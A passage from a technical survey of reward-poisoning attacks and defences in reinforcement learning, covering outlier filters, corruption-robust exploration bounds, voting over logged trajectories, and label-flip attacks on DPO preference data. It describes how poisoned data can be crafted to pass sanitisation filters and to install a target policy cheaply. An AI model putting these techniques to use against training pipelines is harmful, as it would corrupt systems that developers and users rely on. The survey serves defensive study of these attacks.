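Tashman and Cherkaoui's graph, which gives no exact figures, shows that the defended learner kept a higher data rate than the undefended one throughout training, averaged over ten runs. They tested the filter only against sign reversal, which turns a high reward into a conspicuously low one. Shrinking a high reward can bring it closer to ordinary values, and at one setting this harmed an undefended learner more than sign reversal did.

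Their attacker also has no target policy. A least-cost attack that installs one can evade such a filter entirely. In the poisoned four-state chain, the eight rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, and all four altered rewards lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The two rewards farthest from the mean are unaltered, both −2.5, so a stricter filter would discard those first.

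Specific knowledge of the environment is much more useful. In the chain, the true reward depends only on the state, so both actions in a state should earn the same. In the poisoned table, going left in state 3 earns 0.07 and going right earns 0.61. A defender who knows the rule can see that someone altered the table, and can also undo the attack. With α as the unknown multiplier, the true rewards of these two actions are 0.07 + 0.35α and 0.61 − 0.09α. They are equal only if α is about 1.23, which gives the whole true table. (An attacker who knew the rule could obey it by raising both rewards in state 4 until going right was best everywhere, but this would take a larger edit.)

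*Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes comparing rewards across several training environments. Its test signals an attack when the variance of the rewards across environments exceeds the expected clean variance by a chosen factor, so the defender must already know roughly what clean rewards look like in each environment. The test also assumes that the attacker can't alter the rewards in every environment, since adding the same amount in each would leave the variance unchanged. The introduction mentions experimental results, but the paper doesn't present any.

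### Attacks that pass the filter

An attacker who expects a filter can design poisoned data to evade it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed this for text classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Adding poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the training data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on a film-review dataset, even though outlier detectors screened the data.

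The attacker places poisoned examples close together to evade detectors that discard examples far from their nearest neighbours. To evade detectors that measure distance from the centre of the data, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples within the permitted distance. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, all failed against the same detectors. A filter's success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it.

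Tashman and Cherkaoui argue that their filter can handle many kinds of manipulation because it checks for statistical deviations instead of particular attack patterns. This doesn't answer the objection, since Koh and colleagues' attacks avoid such deviations. In *When Critics Disagree* (2026), Tashman and Cherkaoui describe their own attack, which makes small, infrequent changes, as hard to detect, but they don't test it against a filter.

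A filter still restricts what an attacker can do. Wang, Wang and Wang found that in some single-state environments, an attacker who has to pass a statistical test can't succeed. The defender can also collect data that the attacker can't alter, instead of relying on how rewards look.

### Correcting random errors

Repeated measurements can reveal errors that vary between measurements. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that a random process sometimes replaces the true reward with another value. A confusion matrix for this process gives the probability of observing each value for each true value.

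Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1, and in either case the learner observes the wrong value 20% of the time. The learner replaces every observed 1 with 4/3 and every observed 0 with −1/3. If the true reward is 1, the corrected rewards average 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1. If it is 0, they average 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. The corrected rewards vary more than the true ones, and the bound on the number of samples the learner needs rises by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8.

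When the error rates are unknown, the learner estimates them by treating the most frequent reward observed for each state-action pair as the true one and counting how often other values appear. This requires each pair's true reward to be constant, because otherwise the learner can't tell natural variation from error. On five Atari games, the method raised the average score of a standard deep learning algorithm by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

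*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) trains a neural network to predict the distribution of observed rewards from the state, the action and the next state. The learner then trains on rewards corrected towards the most likely range of values. The method also works for continuous rewards, and one version needs no information about the errors. In tests on simulated robots, it came first or within 5% of first in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best existing method. When the rewards were clean, it performed about as well as standard training.

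Both methods rely on most observations of a reward being roughly correct, and a poisoned table violates this assumption. If the attacker has set B's reward to 8, the learner gets 8 every time it looks the reward up. The most frequent value is then 8, the estimated error rate is zero, and the learner corrects nothing. The errors also depend on the state and action, not only on the true reward. In the chain, a true reward of 0.50 can appear as 0.50, 0.13, 0.07 or 0.61.

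### Checking rewards against a trusted source

A defender may be able to look up the true value of some rewards, for example by auditing records or using a secure connection. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study how many checks a learner needs in a problem with a single state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. An attacker can change the reward unless the learner checks it.

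Without checks, the attack is cheap. The attacker replaces the reward with 0 whenever the learner doesn't take the target action. An efficient learner soon stops trying the other actions, so the number of changes grows only in proportion to log T. The simplest defence has two phases:

1. Try the actions and check every reward until the probability of misidentifying the best action is at most 1/T.
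2. Take that action in all remaining rounds and ignore the rewards.

The attacker can't affect the first phase, and the second phase doesn't use the rewards, so the regret is of order log T, as it would be without an attack, no matter how much the attacker changes. The defence also needs on the order of log T checks, and Rangi and colleagues prove that a learner can't restore this regret with substantially fewer.

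The number of checks needed also grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the average rewards of the best action and another. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, two actions that differ by 0.1 require about 1,400 checks, and two that differ by 0.01 require about 140,000. Any fixed number of checks, B, is therefore too small for some problems. Against an attacker without a change budget, the regret with K actions over T rounds can be at least of order T · √(K/B), so halving this loss takes four times as many checks.

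### Comparing several sources

If the defender doesn't know which source to trust, agreement between sources can help. Everitt and colleagues consider learners that can observe a state's reward while in other states, which could happen if a human supervisor sometimes evaluates situations other than the current one.

In one example, there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives false readings. Suppose the learner can read both states' rewards from each state, and both times it reads 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These must be the true rewards, since otherwise both states would be giving false readings. An ordinary learner sees only the current state's reward. If it reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, it can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

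If at most q states give false readings, the learner can recover any reward that it can observe from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With 2q + 1 readings, at least q + 1 are correct, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Likewise, a defender with three separately stored copies of a reward table can restore every entry if the attacker has altered at most one copy. Majority voting fails if the attacker can make the same change to most of the copies.

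### Ties as a sign of an attack

A defender with only one reward table might still find evidence of tampering in ties between policies. An attack that changes the rewards as little as possible lowers the scores of competing policies only as far as the margin requires, so it often leaves several neighbour policies exactly the same distance below the target policy. Such ties would be rare in an unaltered table of irregular numbers. This method is an inference from the mathematics of the attack, and no one has tested it in the work discussed here.

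Suppose a clean environment has 54 neighbour policies, like the grid world, and their gaps to the best policy are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that the two smallest gaps differ by less than 0.0001 is about 0.5%, so several matching gaps would be strong evidence of an attack. The attack on the four-state chain leaves only one tied pair, so a test that looks for several matches would miss it.

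Noise makes the test much less useful. If the defender has to treat gaps within 0.01 of each other as equal, the chance of an accidental match in this example rises to 42%. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is over 99%.

Clean reward tables can also contain exact ties. People who design rewards tend to use round numbers, such as −1 for every ordinary cell in a grid, so two routes of equal length often have the same score. Testing for ties is more informative when the rewards are averages of real measurements and the attacker edited the finished table, because natural ties are then rare and the attack's ties are exact.

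The absence of ties is only weak evidence that a table is clean, because a careful attacker can break them with almost no extra change to the rewards, as in the earlier example with 6.99.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

If a detector misses an attack, the learner adopts the target policy, and the loss has no limit. The worst-case defence avoids this but lowers the score whenever the rewards are unaltered. A defender could use a detector to decide when to apply the worst-case defence.

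With the true rewards 10, 3 and 9 from before, the worst-case defence loses 0.5 in reward if the table is clean, and missing an attack loses 4.33 compared with defending. If half of all tables are poisoned, a detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean tables must catch at least 89% of attacks to do better than always defending. If only one table in ten is poisoned, catching 2% is enough. But if a missed attack reduces reward by 1,000 instead of 4.33, the detector must catch 99.6% even when only one table in ten is poisoned.

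These figures are based on a fixed detection rate. An attacker who can test edits against the detector in advance will choose edits it misses, which is a reason to always defend.

### Combining checks with worst-case planning

A defender can combine the two approaches by using a few checked rewards to narrow down the possibilities, then planning for the worst of those that remain. The following calculations assume a Euclidean least-cost attack and true rewards that don't vary.

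In the three-action example, the possible true rewards of A, B and C are 7 + a, 8 − a − b and 7 + b. Suppose the defender can check only B. If B's true reward is 8, then a and b are both zero and no rewards were altered, so the learner can take B without giving up reward to guard against an attack that didn't happen. If B's true reward is 3, then a + b = 5, and the true rewards of A and C sum to 19. Choosing between A and C with equal probability then guarantees an expected reward of 9.5, compared with 22/3 before the check.

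With several states, the most useful rewards to check are those of the tied actions. The true reward of a tied action depends on only one unknown multiplier, which a single check reveals, so k checks restore a table with k tied pairs. In the chain, checking the reward for going left in state 3 is enough for the learner to follow the best policy and score 0.34 instead of 0.03.

Checks can also show that the least-cost assumption is wrong. In the earlier decoy attack, a defender who checks the decoy action D finds a true reward of 0 instead of the displayed 7. A least-cost attacker never raises the reward of a non-target action, so the defender knows not to rely on the cone.

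The defender should look for ties before filtering or smoothing the table, since even a small correction can hide one. If the true rewards are random, one check gives only a noisy sample, so the defender needs repeated checks, as in the work of Rangi and colleagues. They leave extending their method to problems with several states for future research.

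## Learning algorithms that tolerate limited corruption

A change budget can also limit how much of the data an adversary alters. This kind of limit suits a learner that gathers its own experience or receives thousands of logged records instead of one finished table. Researchers call the amount of altered data C and look for algorithms whose losses grow slowly as C increases. The learner doesn't need to identify which records are false.

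The usual measure of loss is regret over T rounds compared with the best policy. When rewards may be poisoned, the relevant regret is measured in true rewards.

### How a few false rewards do lasting damage

Ordinary learning algorithms are fragile because they stop trying actions that do badly at first. Many rank each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each try. With rewards between 0 and 1, a common bonus after n tries is √(2 ln T / n).

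Suppose action A has an average reward of 0.9 and B has an average reward of 0.5, and the learner plays a million rounds. An adversary replaces A's first 110 rewards with 0. After those 110 rewards, A's bonus has fallen to about 0.5, so the learner drops A before seeing any true reward from it. It then loses 0.4 in nearly every round, or about 400,000 in total.

A learner given an upper limit of 110 false rewards can add 110/n to each action's bonus, where n is the number of times it has tried that action. The false zeros lower A's average by at most 99/n, so A's average plus its bonus never falls below 0.9 if the other rewards are close to their averages. The learner tries B about 600 times before ruling it out, and loses about 240 in reward.

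The larger bonus requires a value for C. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement for problems with several states, where the adversary can rewrite both the rewards and the transitions in C episodes. The algorithm runs about log T copies of a learner side by side, and copy ℓ receives roughly one episode in 2^ℓ. If the adversary corrupts 110 episodes, copy 7 receives one episode in 128, so on average it receives less than one corrupted episode, and a slightly larger bonus is enough to protect it.

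The slow, reliable copies then restrict the fast ones. When copy 7 has enough evidence that B is worse than A, the algorithm removes B from the actions that copies 1 to 6 may choose, so a misled copy has to return to A. In a problem with several states, copy 7 might never visit the states where copy 1 chooses badly, so the algorithm sometimes switches from a less reliable copy to a more reliable one mid-episode, but never the reverse.

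This protection is slow. If copy 7 needs 100 episodes to detect a mistake, the mistake can last for about 12,800 episodes. The bound of Lykouris and colleagues therefore multiplies C by √T.

### From C times √T to C plus √T

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced the loss to order √T + C, still without requiring C to be known. Its method also runs several base algorithms, each built for a different guess at C. A base algorithm with a high guess is safer but explores more than it needs to. The method compares the base algorithms' results and does nearly as well as the base algorithm with the right guess.

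The next table applies the bounds they list to a million episodes, assuming the learner can lose at most 1 per episode. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states and actions.

| Order of the bound | C = 110 | C = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² (Lykouris and colleagues) | 123,100 | Over 6 million |
| √T + C² | 13,100 | About 4 million |
| √((1 + C)T) | 10,500 | 44,700 |
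| √T + C (Wei and colleagues) | 1,110 | 3,000 |

The first two bounds exceed a million when C is 2,000, so they guarantee nothing there.

If an adversary can change rewards by a total of C, no algorithm can avoid a loss of order C. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The adversary shows a reward of 1/2 for both, which changes the reward by 1/2 each round, so its budget lasts 2C rounds. In those rounds the learner can only guess, and it loses 1/2 per round on average, or C in total.

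The additive form is now the standard benchmark for single-state problems too, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour still give √T + C as the best rate for problems with a finite number of states, with a matching lower bound. They also point out that this bound is weak against an adversary who makes a large change at a single state in every episode, because C then grows in proportion to T and the bound allows the learner to lose a fixed amount per episode forever.

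### Rewards that are false in every episode

Some recent bounds seem to escape this limit. In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, Li and Tsuchiya (2026) study a setting where an adversary chooses new rewards for every episode, while the transitions are fixed but unknown. For T episodes with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they prove a regret bound of order H√(SAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With 18 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, this expression is about 85,000, compared with 360,000 for one of the best earlier bounds.

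But this regret counts the rewards the adversary chose. A learner that sees 7, 8 and 7 in every round and always takes B has no regret by this measure, although it misses 7 per round when the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9. To convert the bound to true rewards, one adds 2C, where C is the sum over episodes of the largest change to any policy's return. (The change can make the best policy look worse by that much and the learner's policy look better by as much again.)

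The same caution applies to *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), which proves a bound of order U + √(UC) for a learner that sees all the rewards after each episode. U depends on the problem and grows only as (log T)². A bound that grows as √C can't hold for true rewards, given the two-action argument above.

An adversary who falsifies the reward after seeing the learner's action is harder to resist. Against such an adversary, Exp3's correction for rarely taken actions also magnifies the false rewards. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) study single-state problems in which d features determine the reward. Their algorithm limits the loss to order d√T + dC against this kind of adversary, and no algorithm can improve on the dC term by more than logarithmic factors.

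Here the learner has to know C, or at least an upper bound. That makes the cheap attack described by Rangi and colleagues much more expensive: the attacker now has to exceed the budget the learner assumes. A high assumed budget costs the learner reward even if nobody attacks. (In some environments, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found, no cheap attack succeeds even against an ordinary learner.)

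### When a fixed share of episodes is false

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, assume that the adversary controls a fraction ε of all episodes, however long training lasts. In those episodes, it can replace any reward and any next state after seeing what the learner did. Under this assumption, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy, even with infinite data. For every algorithm, there is a problem where its return is at least ε/(2(1 − γ)) below the best with probability at least 1/4. The score multiplies returns by 1 − γ, which makes this gap ε/2.

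They start from natural policy gradient, a common method for large problems. The learner collects a batch of episodes, fits a linear model that predicts the return of each action, raises the probability of actions with high predicted returns, and repeats. If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, this method limits the damage to order √ε without any defence, because a small share of bounded errors can't move the fitted model far.

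When rewards are unbounded, the algorithm needs to filter the data. After each fit, it computes how each data point pulls on the model and finds the direction in which these pulls vary most. If the variation is suspiciously large, it removes points with an extreme pull in that direction and refits the model. The guarantee becomes order ε^(1/4), and the algorithm doesn't need ε as an input.

These rates leave out large factors. In a problem with finitely many states, two actions and γ = 0.99, the √ε bound for 1% corruption is about 14,000 before constants are included, while no policy's return can exceed 100. Even with γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if the adversary controls fewer than about one episode in 2,000. Both figures assume the most favourable starting distribution, one that already covers the states the best policy visits.

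The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots on six tasks while an attacker reversed the rewards in 1% of the episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard algorithm failed on all six tasks, and in a separate run with a factor of 100, a robot learned to run backwards. The filtered version performed about as well as standard training without an attack. On the hardest task, the standard algorithm withstood factors of up to 4, and the filter caught more of the false data as the factor grew. None of these attacks made small edits toward a chosen policy, which would be harder for a filter to detect.

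### Fixed logs: training in parts and voting

A learner with a fixed log can't try an action again to check an odd result. If an action appears in fewer records than the adversary can alter, the adversary can rewrite all the learner's data on it. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work proving that resisting corruption is strictly harder with logged data than with live exploration. That earlier work also adapts least-squares value iteration, which works backwards from the last step and estimates values by regression. The robust variants have guarantees that hold with high probability, but only if rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

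COPA works with any training algorithm. It certifies a policy's actions in three steps:

1. Assign each logged trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at that trajectory.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, let the 50 policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

An altered trajectory can affect at most two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Each affected policy can switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the votes are 35, 10 and 5, the lead is 25, so the leading action still wins however 12 of the policies change. The attacker could therefore have altered six trajectories in any way without changing the action.

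The certificate doesn't improve with more data. A unanimous vote among 50 policies withstands up to 12 altered trajectories, whether the log contains a thousand or a million. Splitting the log into more groups raises this limit but leaves each policy less data to learn from.

Wu and colleagues also certify a minimum total reward. For a given number of alterations, they list every action that could win the vote in each state, follow all the resulting paths through the environment, and take the lowest total. This requires a deterministic environment where the defender can run the policies and see true rewards. The learner with a single poisoned table doesn't have such an environment.

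They tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulation. The method tolerated the most poisoning in Freeway. Pooling votes over the last few time steps helped in that game because good actions rarely change from one moment to the next. In Breakout and the driving simulation, pooling was often worse than ordinary voting.

The action certificate guarantees only that the attack did not change the chosen action. It is just as strong when all 50 policies agree on a poor action as when they agree on a good one. It also limits the number of altered trajectories, regardless of how much each one changed, so it does not cover an attacker who shifts every reward slightly.

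### Few false records or many

The two kinds of guarantee fail in opposite cases. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10, and a log contains 1,500 records for A, 1,500 for B and 20 for C. The average rewards are 7 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C.

A learner that assumes at most 20 records are false can calculate that they shift the average of A or B by at most 20 × 10 / 1,500, or about 0.13. B is then worth at least 7.87 and A at least 6.87, while C could be worth anything, so the learner chooses B. The least-cost defence treats the same case as a target and two tied actions, and chooses each of the three a third of the time.

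| | Adversary falsified only C's records | Least-cost attacker shifted every record |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards of A, B and C | 7, 8, 0 | 10, 3, 9 |
| False records | 20 of 3,020 | 3,020 of 3,020 |
| Learner that assumes at most 20 false records | Promised 7.87, earns 8 | Promised 7.87, earns 3 |
| Least-cost defence | Promised 7.33, earns 5 | Promised 7.33, earns 7.33 |

In the first case, changing under 1% of the records invalidates the guarantee of the least-cost defence, and a learner that trusted the averages would have earned 8. In the second, the limit of 20 is far too low. Raising it to 3,020 doesn't help, because any record could then be false and the guaranteed reward for every action is 0.

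The bounds for online learning stop being informative in the same way. If the attacker shows rewards of 7, 8 and 7 instead of 10, 3 and 9 in every round, the largest change is 5. The 2C term alone then allows a loss of 10 per round, which is more than the 7 lost by choosing the worst action.

### False preference labels

An attacker can corrupt reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has no table of rewards to alter, by reversing people's choices between answers. One form of this learning, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a policy on these choices without first inferring a reward. It makes the chosen answers more likely relative to a reference policy.

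*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can flip any K of N preference labels, for any purpose. The defender knows an upper bound on K but has no trusted labels. The analysis covers log-linear policies, which choose answers according to a weighted sum of fixed features.

For such policies, flipping a label changes that comparison's effect on training by a constant amount, proportional to the distance between the two answers' features. The defender can compute this impact before training, and it is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. The main method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest impact, without trying to find the flipped ones, and trains normally on the rest. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the high-impact ones less weight.

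Yang and colleagues bound how far any set of K flips can move the training gradient from its clean value. With the impacts in descending order, s₁, s₂ and so on, the part of the bound that the defender can compute is

(s₁ + … + s_K + K · s_{K+1}) / N + K · s_{K+1} / (N − K)

The first term allows for the information lost with the removed comparisons, and the second for flips among those that remain. Without any defence, K flips can move the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K) / N, which is never larger than this bound. The computable guarantee for trimming is therefore no better than the one for ordinary training. Trimming helps only if the removed comparisons would have added little information to those that remain, and Yang and colleagues state that their bounds don't rank the methods.

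The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped. The metric was the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data, so lower is better.

| Attack | Method | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the highest-impact comparisons | DPO | 0.155 |
| | Soft trimming | 0.064 |
| | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Steers the policy toward a target | DPO with a penalty | 0.1296 |
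| | Soft trimming with the same penalty | 0.1232 |
| | Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.1176 |

The first attack is the best case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the comparisons the attacker flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data. Against the targeted attack, which is closer to the kind the least-cost defence addresses, trimming lowers the divergence by only 9%. When the attacker flips fewer labels, trimming can do more harm than good.

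The method applies a fixed rule and then bounds the damage over all possible attacks, whereas the least-cost defence optimizes a worst case. It also measures performance against clean training rather than true reward, and doesn't use the fact that a targeted attacker wants a particular policy.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends protection to several learners at once, using estimation methods that resist outliers. The resulting error includes a term of order √(dε), where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of false data. With 100 features and 1% false data, this term is of order 1, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

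### The defences side by side

| Defence | Assumption about the attack | What the defender needs | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a cone | Smallest edit that installs the target policy | The attacker's cost measure, the transitions and a nearly exact poisoned table | A minimum true score, however large the edit | Decoys, noise or another cost measure change which pairs are tied |
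| Worst case over a ball | Total edit below a limit, for any purpose | The limit and the transitions | A minimum true score that falls as the limit rises | The edit exceeds the limit, or a high limit makes the learner ignore the rewards |
| Detection and correction | False rewards look unusual or contradict a trusted source | Clean samples, repeated measurements or checks | Near-normal learning with enough checks; usually none for filters | The edits look normal and nobody checks them |
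| Corruption-tolerant exploration | Limited total corruption C, for any purpose | Live exploration, and a bound on C if the adversary sees each action first | Loss of order √T + C in problems with finitely many states | C grows in proportion to the data |
| Training in parts and voting | Few altered trajectories | Enough data to train many policies | The same action as without the attack | Small edits to many trajectories |
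| Trimming preference data | At most K flipped labels | An upper bound on K and fixed features | Limited distance from clean training | K is too low, or so high that trimming discards useful data |
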